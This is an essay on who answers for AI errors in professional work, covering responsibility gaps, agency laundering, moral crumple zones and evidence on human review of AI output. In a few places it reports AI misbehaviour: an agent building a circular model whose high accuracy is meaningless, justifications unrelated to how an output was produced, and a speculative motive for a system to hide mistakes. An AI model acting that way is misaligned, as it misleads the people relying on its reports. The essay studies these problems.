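An AI system that beats most professionals will still get some cases wrong, and the people it harms will want to know whom to ask. The usual view is that a person who makes a mistake at work deserves blame only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and what might come of it. She may lack control, as when someone knocks a surgeon's arm during an operation, or knowledge, as when a factory puts the wrong tablets in a pharmacist's bottle.

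Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause more and more harm for which nobody meets both conditions. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether he was right and, if he was, who should answer for the harm.

### How everyone can have an excuse

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual mostly settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. We apply the same rule to a candle, even without a written manual. If it burns normally and the house catches fire, we blame the owner, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

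Nobody can write such a manual for a system that works out its own rules. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. Suppose a rural clinic uses the program, it wrongly finds cancer in a farmer's biopsy, and he sells his farm before another hospital discovers the mistake.

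The developer designed the training procedure, but she didn't write the rule that the program applied to the farmer's cells. That rule is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it, so she could only look for errors by running tests, which she did. She also chose the less dangerous kind of error. She had plenty of control over the program in general, but she couldn't have foreseen this result.

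The clinic employed the doctor, decided to buy the program, and could have switched it off. But it knew only the published error rates and had no pathologist whose readings it could compare with the program's.

The doctor who gave the farmer his result had the last chance to stop the mistake, but she can't read biopsy slides, which is why the clinic has the program. If clinic policy requires her to act on the result, she lacks control as well as knowledge. Having an expert check every slide would solve the problem, but Matthias points out that a clinic with such an expert wouldn't have needed the program.

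The developer, the clinic and the doctor all have a decent excuse. Matthias thought society couldn't realistically give up such machines, and that blaming people for what they couldn't control would be unjust.

His argument works best for systems that go on learning after delivery. He describes office lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building, and imagines one stranding an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can't predict this because the lift has changed since it left the factory and learns partly by trying things that turn out badly. If a developer freezes a diagnostic program before release, however, she can test the exact version that the clinic will use, which gives her back some control even though she still can't read the program's rule.

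The argument is weakest on what the developer knew. She didn't know that this biopsy would fool the program, but she knew roughly how many would. Matthias sets statistical knowledge aside in a footnote, because knowing how 97% of lifts perform doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. But we often blame people on the basis of such knowledge. A brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand contains glass can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. So the developer can be to blame for releasing a program with too high an error rate, even if she isn't to blame for the farmer's particular result. If the rate was reasonable and she was honest about it, perhaps nobody is to blame and the farmer was very unlucky.

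### Punishment, explanation and foresight

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose one of them bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and the officer who sent it out didn't control what it chose. In Sparrow's view, the weapon can't take the blame either, because nothing we could do to it would count as punishment. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Matthias had also seen a choice between giving up the machines and accepting that no one would be responsible for what they did, and he expected people to keep using them.

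Sparrow's conclusion depends on rules specific to war. Medicine has no equivalent rule that a clinic may use a test only if someone would deserve blame for each wrong result.

The legal scholar John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. After a serious harm, people want to see someone punished, even when the machine can't be a fitting target and no human deserves it. The danger is that they find a scapegoat. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites M. C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how, after a crash in an automated car, the blame may fall on the person at the wheel, who usually had no say in the design. The farmer's doctor is in a similar position.

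Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one responsibility gap, a gap in blame that they call the culpability gap, and that AI didn't create it. Large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms to which dozens of people each contribute a little. This is called the "problem of many hands", and AI adds more contributors.

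A second gap concerns explanation. The farmer may not want to blame his doctor, but he may well ask why she told him he had cancer. If she can only answer that the diagnosis came from the program, she can't give him the reasons people ordinarily owe each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in moral accountability, and their example is also a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis.

Public bodies also owe explanations to citizens, but these can be hard to get, partly because of how the work is organised. Officials who met claimants in person once had considerable discretion. Much of it has moved to the programmers and data analysts who turn the law into software, often at private companies that voters can't remove. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has described contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain errors in the welfare systems they ran for American states. Even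 when a program's makers fully understand it, a claimant may have nobody to ask about a decision.

The remaining gap arises before anything goes wrong, when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the training or courage to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology company manager who sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that any side effects are someone else's responsibility.

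The gaps need different remedies. Software that explains its output may help the farmer's doctor, but it won't make a contractor talk or change the manager's mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would design the whole system, including both the people and the machine, so that it responds to the right human reasons and the people in it can do their part. This goal is hard to disagree with, but it leaves much of the practical work to be done.

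The second gap probably matters most for professional work. Many medical errors are nobody's fault, with or without AI, but patients ask their doctors for reasons every day.

### Is there a gap at all?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies to the idea of responsibility gaps by whether the writer doubts that they exist, accepts them without much concern, or thinks they are a real worry. The philosopher Daniel Tigard doubts that they exist in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can trace a harm back to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and it isn't fitting to hold the machine responsible either, then there was never anyone to hold responsible and it was a mistake to demand someone.

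The second half of this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. A drowning man needs a lifeguard even if the beach doesn't have one, and the lack of one doesn't show that he was confused. Likewise, the farmer's claim to an explanation rests on what happened to him and what the clinic undertook to do, not on whether the clinic kept anyone who could explain.

A stronger reason for doubt is that people already answer for much that they don't control. The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares users of AI systems to managers, who are responsible for the staff they direct without choosing each of their actions. A consultant answers for her junior doctors, and a minister for an agency with thousands of employees. Others compare users to the owners of trained animals. The comparison with staff is flawed because a junior doctor is answerable too. The consultant can ask him what he was thinking, learn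 from the reply, and pass it on to the patient. An owner can't question an animal this way, but animals aren't given work such as diagnosing cancer.

The philosopher Peter Königs asks people who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and why they matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that they matter because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. But safety rules and liability without fault could deal with a good part of both problems.

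Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some gaps in blame will occur, and compare them to bridge collapses that happen even though everyone involved took proper care. We tolerate such collapses as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what proper care for a bridge is, but lawyers still disagree about what it would be for AI. The objection will weaken if standards of care for AI develop.

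A laboratory test seems the most useful comparison for professional work. A man comes to hospital with chest pain, and the doctor orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. She couldn't explain the chemistry behind the test. Unusual antibodies in his blood cause a falsely high reading, so she sends him for an invasive procedure he doesn't need.

By Matthias's standards, this doctor is about as hard to hold responsible as the farmer's doctor, because she didn't control the analyser and couldn't have predicted the error. Yet hardly anyone would say that troponin tests create a responsibility gap, which suggests that a doctor's reliance on something she can't explain isn't enough to create one.

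One difference is that the test covers only a narrow question, and the doctor judges the rest. She can tell the patient why she ordered it, what a high reading usually means, and how this one fitted with his pain and his heart tracing. The cancer program, by contrast, is used to answer the question the farmer brought to the clinic. The other difference is that the doctor can turn to the laboratory when she can't explain an error herself. Its staff know the common causes of false readings, can run the sample again by another method, and may well find the antibodies.

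An AI system that measures one thing, fails in familiar ways and is supported by experts needn't create a responsibility gap. The same software could create one in a clinic where nobody can investigate a surprising result. This fits Giubilini's suggestion, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, that the language of responsibility gaps in medicine reveals something about obligations health professionals had before AI and independently of it.

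### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we'd be appalled if he drove on, or told the parents it had nothing to do with him. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, builds a theory on this reaction. He holds that a person who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it if she had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

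Kiener's argument for this starts from an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. Once he has hit one, the next best thing includes facing the parents, telling them what happened and assuring them that he took care. An answer as short as "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" may be enough.

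If Kiener is right, the farmer can ask several parties to answer for the false diagnosis. The developer, the clinic and the doctor all contributed to it, and all had a duty to guard against it. Kiener would hold each of them responsible for the whole error, not just a share. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds a car up whenever it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and the owner has fitted economical tyres with less grip. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. The engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, though someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to do so.

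The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks the lorry driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his. Even if Kiener is right that people owe the farmer an answer, his standard for an answer is low. The farmer could hear three sincere apologies and still have no idea why the program classified healthy cells as cancerous.

Kiener sees a practical problem with having so many people to ask. Questioning everyone who worked on a system is hopeless, and picking one of them is arbitrary. He proposes that someone in a suitable position voluntarily take responsibility. He and the philosopher David Enoch had argued earlier that a person can make herself responsible for something by declaring that she is. Critics replied that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that the responsibility already existed, and that the declaration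 makes it fair for others to hold this particular person to it. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose something similar for medicine, where the people involved would share the responsibility.

The value of taking responsibility depends largely on who takes it. If a hospital's contract says that the clinician takes responsibility for the software's output, she accepts it to keep her job, and the hospital has arranged for her to take the blame when the system fails. Taking responsibility helps the farmer when the people who take it can find out what went wrong and change the system.

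### Does it have to be an individual?

An organisation is often best placed to answer for delegated work that goes wrong. A clinic keeps records after its staff have left, can compare hundreds of biopsies, can combine what several people each know only in part, and can threaten to stop paying the developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains why it matters that an organisation can answer for software. The programmer may be at fault but far from the harm, while the user who directly causes the harm has often done nothing wrong. An inquiry that looks for one guilty person may therefore find no one.

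The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question and penalise it. This definition does not require the actor to be one human being. A hospital, for example, can explain its actions to an inspectorate that has the power to restrict them. Several philosophers go further and argue that organisations are themselves responsible agents, not just collections of responsible people.

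An organisation can only explain itself through people, and everyone in it can easily assume that explaining is somebody else's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people find that several parties are responsible, they tend to consider each one less responsible. John Ladd, one of the writers it discusses, denied that this follows, since one person being responsible doesn't mean that the others aren't. He and Helen Nissenbaum recommended starting from the assumption that someone is responsible. Nissenbaum would abandon that assumption only if a careful investigation showed that the malfunction was nobody's fault.

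The farmer probably needs both kinds of answer. He needs the clinic as an institution to stop the program from making the same mistake with the next patient, and he needs a particular person who can hear his objection, reopen his file and reverse the result. That person needn't have made the original decision, just as courts of appeal can reverse decisions that other judges made.

Accountability therefore doesn't require a human to judge every case at the time. A clinic could let the program decide alone and still be accountable for the results, as long as the clinic can investigate complaints and has given someone the authority to overturn decisions. But few patients will complain about a false diagnosis they have no reason to doubt, so a right to appeal protects them less than it protects a taxpayer who can see that the bill is wrong.

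### Whose judgement was it?

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser thinks that even when a human approves each decision and is willing to take the blame, an AI tool may make it hard to find anyone whose value judgements the decision expresses. He calls this an attributability gap.

A program might recommend surgery for a 78-year-old with a slow-growing tumour. That recommendation depends on a judgment about how many weeks of pain and confusion an extra year of life is worth. The surgeon reads it, finds it reasonable, and operates. She could have refused, and she knows how often the program is wrong, so she meets both conditions for blame. But she never weighed the pain against the extra year herself. If the program learned that tradeoff from thousands of old cases, the developers didn't weigh it either.

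Software that only supplies information can have the same effect. A doctor who acts on the label "high risk" adopts the value judgement built into it, and Doctronic's referral threshold contains a similar judgement.

Professionals routinely adopt other people's judgements. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, describes an emergency department nurse who places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue because the hospital's guidelines class her as low risk. The woman has a heart attack while she waits. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were at fault, responsibility lies with the people who wrote them. Alrawashdeh would let computers make "derivative" decisions like the nurse's, which apply a rule somebody else made, and would keep "original" decisions for people.

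The guidelines in the nurse's case come from a committee that considered the trade-off and can defend it. The surgeon's case is unusual because a program that learns its trade-offs from data makes new decisions while appearing to apply ones that people have already made.

A professional can still make a judgement her own when someone or something else suggested it. If the surgeon weighs the pain against the extra year, discusses both with the patient, and would defend the trade-off herself, the decision is hers. A fair test is whether she can say what would have made her reject the recommendation. If she can't, she has probably just passed it on.

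### Agency laundering

Sometimes a person makes a decision but wants to hide their part in it. They use a technology or a procedure to carry it out, then let it prevent others from demanding an account when the result is bad. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. They apply the idea to the algorithms that some American schools have used to evaluate teachers, among other cases.

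Suppose a hospital wants to free up beds, so it buys software that recommends when to discharge patients and asks the supplier to tune it towards earlier dates. When a family protests that their father can't yet climb the stairs, the ward manager tells them that the system has determined he is ready. The hospital is presenting its own decision as the computer's, as Moor's company does with its staff cuts.

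Responsibility laundering is easy to confuse with a responsibility gap, because in both cases the family can't find anyone who will answer. In a gap, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, but the hospital managers who ordered the change do, since they controlled the setting and knew what it would do. The remedy is to find out who chose the system, who adjusted it, and who gains from the result. Using the term "responsibility gap" loosely can help the launderer by making a deliberate choice sound like a philosophical puzzle.

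The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why blaming the computer works. The machine is usually the last step before the harm, and it often does a job that a responsible human used to do. People also readily credit computers with intentions. Once they have found a culprit they stop looking, and phrases like "computer error" encourage this. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn suggested in 1992 that designers should make software seem less like an agent, so that users would remember who was making the decisions. Chatbots that apologise in the first person instead make software seem more like an agent.

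A manager can delegate a decision without hiding her responsibility for it, for example by telling the family that she chose the software, explaining why she wanted earlier discharges, and offering to look at their father's case. She may have made a bad choice, but the family can argue with her about it.

### Could the AI itself be accountable?

Most writers on the subject, like the page attributed to IBM, rule out holding the machine itself accountable. *Beyond the loop* (van Berlo, 2025), a master's thesis in accounting, argues that they rule it out too quickly. The thesis divides accountability into answerability, responsibility and openness to sanctions. It helps here to divide it slightly differently, into giving reasons, being open to sanction, and having a stake in the outcome.

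AI systems look strongest at giving reasons. They can produce a justification on request, at any length and without getting defensive. Van Berlo responds to the usual complaint that these systems are black boxes by drawing on accounting research. That research finds that people can't fully explain their own actions either, so no professional would meet a standard of full transparency.

However, a fluent justification may have little to do with what produced the output, as in the worry about the "syntax monster" in the courtroom. Answering for a decision also involves more than explaining it. When the farmer's doctor admits that she should have asked for a second biopsy, she commits herself to doing so next time, and her colleagues can remind her of it. A system can produce the same admission, but nothing commits it to acting differently unless someone changes the software.

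Whether an AI system is open to sanction depends on what sanctions are for. If they are meant to prevent a repeat of the error, an AI system can be sanctioned, since a developer can retrain it and a hospital can take away its permission to act without approval. Van Berlo thinks AI could be better than people at "instrumental" accountability, the formal kind in which an actor reports to a superior and faces consequences. People under close monitoring often start protecting themselves, and an AI system might not.

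Sparrow objected that a punishment has to be something the offender can suffer. Retraining an AI system looks more like repair. In practice, withdrawing a system punishes the company that owns it, which loses the work the system was doing. Companies don't feel pain either, but fines still change what they do because the people who run and own them don't want to lose money.

Having a stake means that something matters to the one who has to answer for the work. Alrawashdeh argues that a moral agent has to grasp moral reasons, and that this takes consciousness, feelings and some experience of pain. In her view, a computer without these can harm someone but can't wrong him, any more than a heart attack can. A victim can confront a human wrongdoer about what he did, and Alrawashdeh thinks this is an important part of coming to terms with it.

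According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List takes a more permissive view, suggesting that some AI systems may be similar enough to organised groups, such as companies, to bear a kind of moral and legal responsibility. We hold companies responsible without requiring them to have feelings of their own. The analogy seems weakest on accountability, though, because the people in a company do have feelings and can be ashamed of what it did or lose their jobs over it.

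Van Berlo tries to show that AI could meet the usual requirements of intentionality, consciousness and free will by interpreting each at several levels. This makes the requirements easier to meet, but a victim who wants somebody to be sorry may have the more demanding interpretation in mind, and nobody knows whether an AI system could ever meet it. Deliberately giving a system something to lose would be a poor way to find out, because it could give the system a motive to hide its mistakes, as the fear of losing a job does for a person.

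For now, an AI system can supply material for an account, and people can correct the system, but there is little reason to think it has anything at stake. Even a system that met all three conditions wouldn't relieve anyone else of responsibility. If, as Kiener argues, one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, the clinic would still have to answer for using the system.

### Gaps we might welcome

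All of these proposals assume that a gap is bad, but Danaher thinks some gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and meeting one means failing the other. For example, a physician may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. She may have good grounds for her choice, but she will still feel that she failed the patient who died, and Danaher thinks that feeling reflects a real failure.

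People cope with such choices in three ways, none of them ideal. They can comfort themselves with the false belief that there was no real conflict. They can face the choice honestly and live with it, which is painful and exposes them to blame from everyone who would have chosen differently. Or they can get someone else to decide, which moves the burden onto that person. Danaher's example is the moderators whom Facebook employs to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to.

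A machine isn't troubled by the choices it makes, so delegating to it could remove some of the burden instead of moving it, but only if we don't hold a person responsible for those choices. A physician who is blamed for each one bears the burden again. Danaher doesn't claim that this holds for every decision. He also warns that some systems increase the burden of tragic choices, presumably because designers may have to decide in advance whose life to prioritize.

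Most professional mistakes aren't tragic in this sense. The farmer's biopsy had a right answer, and getting it wrong served no competing obligation. Danaher's argument applies better to rationing intensive care beds or public money, where he thinks such conflicts are common.

Even there, it supports the claim that no one is to blame much better than the claim that no one owes an explanation. The hospital could toss a coin when the reasons on both sides are perfectly balanced. If it uses a program instead, the program presumably ranks some patients above others for a reason. The family of the 80-year-old might agree that no doctor should be blamed for his death and still want the hospital to tell them why its system ranked the younger patient higher.

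## What human review and sign-off achieve

Organisations that use AI for professional work usually promise that a person will check the output before it takes effect. This check is meant to catch some of the errors. The reviewer also signs off, formally approving the work and accepting responsibility for it, so that anyone harmed has a named person to ask for an explanation. But a reviewer can easily sign off without checking the work, and even conscientious checking sometimes adds more errors than it removes.

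### From draft to signature

Imagine a clinic where an AI system drafts replies to patients' messages and a doctor approves each one. A man with a sore knee asks whether he can take ibuprofen. In the draft, the answer is yes, with food, for up to a week. But he is on a blood thinner, and taking both could make him bleed internally.

The doctor needs evidence to check the draft against. If her screen shows only the patient's question and the proposed answer, both will seem sensible, and she can see the mistake only if she opens his medication list.

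To check whether an answer is right, a reviewer has to form her own view of the right answer, which takes time and skill because it means doing much of the original job. On the GDPval tasks, reviewing an attempt took experts more than a quarter as long as doing the work. A doctor who has ten seconds to review each message can check little more than its grammar.

To detect the error, the doctor has to compare the draft with her own view and notice the difference. The error here is an omission, which is probably harder to spot than a wrong number. She then needs the authority to rewrite the reply, hold it back or phone the man without getting into trouble for the delay. If the clinic ranks its doctors by messages cleared per hour, she is formally allowed to do these things, but taking the time to do them lowers her ranking.

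A professional can sign a message in about a second, though she should know what she is accepting and be free to refuse. The man who receives it sees her name at the bottom whether or not she opened his records, so her signature is no evidence that she did.

Doctors find it hard to catch errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor addressed all four, and roughly two-thirds of the doctors missed each error.

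*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed set of working rules not yet tested in the field, would give every AI output a named human owner. Bara points out that this takes up the time of an organisation's most skilled people, which AI was adopted to save, because checking the output properly requires their skills. Reviewers also tend to check the output less closely because it looks polished, even though it needs closer checking.

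### When review adds errors

Suppose the clinic's system drafts 1,000 replies and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 20. She also introduces errors into 2% of the 950 good drafts, perhaps by changing a dose that was right, which adds 19. The patients receive 39 wrong replies instead of 50.

A more hurried colleague catches only 30%. He leaves 35 of the original 50 errors and adds the same 19, for a total of 54, so his patients are slightly worse off than they would have been without his review.

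In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × spoil rate

With these error and spoil rates, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the errors to reduce the total. This threshold rises as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, a reviewer who spoils 2% of the good ones adds about 20 errors, which doubles the total even if she catches all 10 original errors.

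Some errors do more harm than others, which this count leaves out. Suppose 5 of the 50 wrong replies are dangerous and do 10 units of harm each, while the other 45 do 1 unit each. Without review, the total harm is 50 + 45 = 95 units. Now suppose the hurried colleague's 15 catches include all 5 dangerous replies, and the good drafts he spoils do only 1 unit of harm each. He still sends out 54 wrong replies, but they do only 54 units of harm. A reviewer who is good at catching dangerous errors can therefore be worth having even if she increases the total number of errors.

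### Doctors with the last word

A recent experiment makes it possible to estimate both rates. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the answer from the AI system CORA, with passages it cited from textbooks, guidelines and case reports, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

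This is a clear success for AI as an adviser. But the published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). If we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA, they caught 31 of its 92 errors, about a third, and answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 cases it got right, about 10%. They finished with 128 errors, 36 more than if they had copied CORA every time.

Software looks better on exam-style questions than it would with real patients, who can show the doctor a rash that isn't in the text. Chanda and colleagues also didn't design the experiment as a test of review. Still, the participants were mostly experienced specialists, and they had worked out their own answers first and had the sources in front of them, which is more than many reviewers get.

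The sources both helped and hurt the physician's review. When CORA was wrong, she kept her own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where she thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where she thought one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that showing reviewers more evidence can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Humans and AI together

The same pattern appears across a much larger body of research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so an average person with AI roughly matched someone at the 70th percentile without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their 2024 meta-analysis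 of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, had found a smaller deficit of 0.23.

The less favourable comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, and the results vary a great deal between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know beforehand which will be better. Even so, two meta-analyses with almost no studies in common found that adding a person to a strong system doesn't usually combine the strengths of both.

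Results in medicine look similar. Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the physician Rajiva Gupta in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* likewise reports that teams outperformed both less often than expected. It adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

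*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials of doctors using AI. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, it improved their decisions about managing patients but made them slower. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

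Review may not save much time either. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference in time between clinicians with and without a language model across the three studies that measured it. The model improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26–36% of them still contained factual errors.

The bluntest conclusion from this research, published in the trade magazine Medical Economics, is that once AI alone is reliably better at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. That fits the averages, but most of these studies measure how many answers were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. So we have decent evidence about whether a reviewer improves the answer, but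 hardly any about whether patients who later ask the reviewer for an explanation get a better one.

### Automation bias

Even competent, hardworking people can miss a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when contrary information is available. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

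The experiment shows that experts may defer to a wrong label on an image even when they can see the image for themselves. It can't be used to estimate how many patients such errors would affect, because a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that is wrong in 30% of cases.

Human review seems to fail most when AI output is hardest to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports research in which people deferred more to an AI system as its output became harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. Better systems may also make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect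 one.

But reviewers don't always adopt the AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, a tenth of the wrong predictions and 0.2% of the total. The model's developers ran this analysis, and the pathologists knew they were in a trial. Even so, automation bias clearly varies with the task and the setting, so an organisation can't tell whether its reviewers will behave like the radiologists or the pathologists without measuring it.

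### Too many drafts

Most experiments give reviewers a fixed set of cases, but in an office the number of drafts can grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 software developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit changes to the shared code as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before they go in. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

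Within ten months, the company was producing about three times as many changes as in early 2025, and it attributed around 90% of them to AI. The number of human reviewers had grown by only half, so the load on each had doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. AI reviewers took on much of the reviewing, covering about 84% of changes by the end.

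Developers had to undo about the same share of changes as before, and weren't unusually likely to file a bug fix soon after submitting AI-written code. Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in two years, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Human review was also how colleagues learned what was in the code, and someone who approves a change without comment may not be able to explain it later.

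In other cases, careful review of AI-written code has taken extra time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes get no review at all.

### Too little understanding

Skill doesn't guarantee good review either, as a small study from October 2026 shows. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while they used an AI agent on a data-science problem. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using data that didn't record whether anyone had left.

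Without human intervention, the agent makes up a substitute for the missing information from some of the columns in the data, then uses the same columns to "predict" it. The resulting accuracy is above 90% but meaningless. Participants handed in 20 notebooks, of which only 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had this flaw, even though the instructions had told everyone that the information was missing.

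Only two of the experts and none of the novices realised that their model was circular. On questions about what they had just built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One had handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but couldn't explain them at all.

The people who understood their work best finished 30% of it on average, while the rest finished 76%. People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. These findings are tentative, because the study had 20 participants from one company and set a strict time limit on a task that normally takes days. Still, a manager who rewarded finished notebooks would have rewarded many of the people least able to vouch for them.

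### Moral crumple zones

Reviewers can be blamed for errors they couldn't realistically catch, as can the person at the wheel of an automated car. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

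One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but the system had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control at a very difficult moment. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots.

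The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car had a similar aftermath. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been watching a show on her phone, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The crumple zone works so well because operators, like her, have often done something wrong. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers stayed alert, and people are notoriously bad at watching a machine that almost never needs intervention.

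The doctor approving replies could end up in the same position. If she misses the blood thinner on her two-hundredth message of the day, the clinic can point to her signature. The clinic chose the software, the length of the queue and what her screen shows, but the patient can't see anyone's signature on those choices.

### The case against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) thinks lawmakers have relied far too heavily on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some told officials to use their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

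He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that oversight rules do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use. An agency facing complaints that its fraud-detection software is unfair can answer that an official always makes the final decision, and people then argue about the official instead of the software.

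Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

An agency should probably decide whether to buy a system before it decides how people will review it, since a reviewer can't fix a system the agency should never have bought. Once the agency has chosen well, a reviewer who doesn't improve the average decision may still be useful for hearing appeals or noticing that the office has started turning away everyone from one town. Reviewers also need time and authority for that work, and they have little of either if they spend all day approving drafts.

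### Reviewing fewer things better

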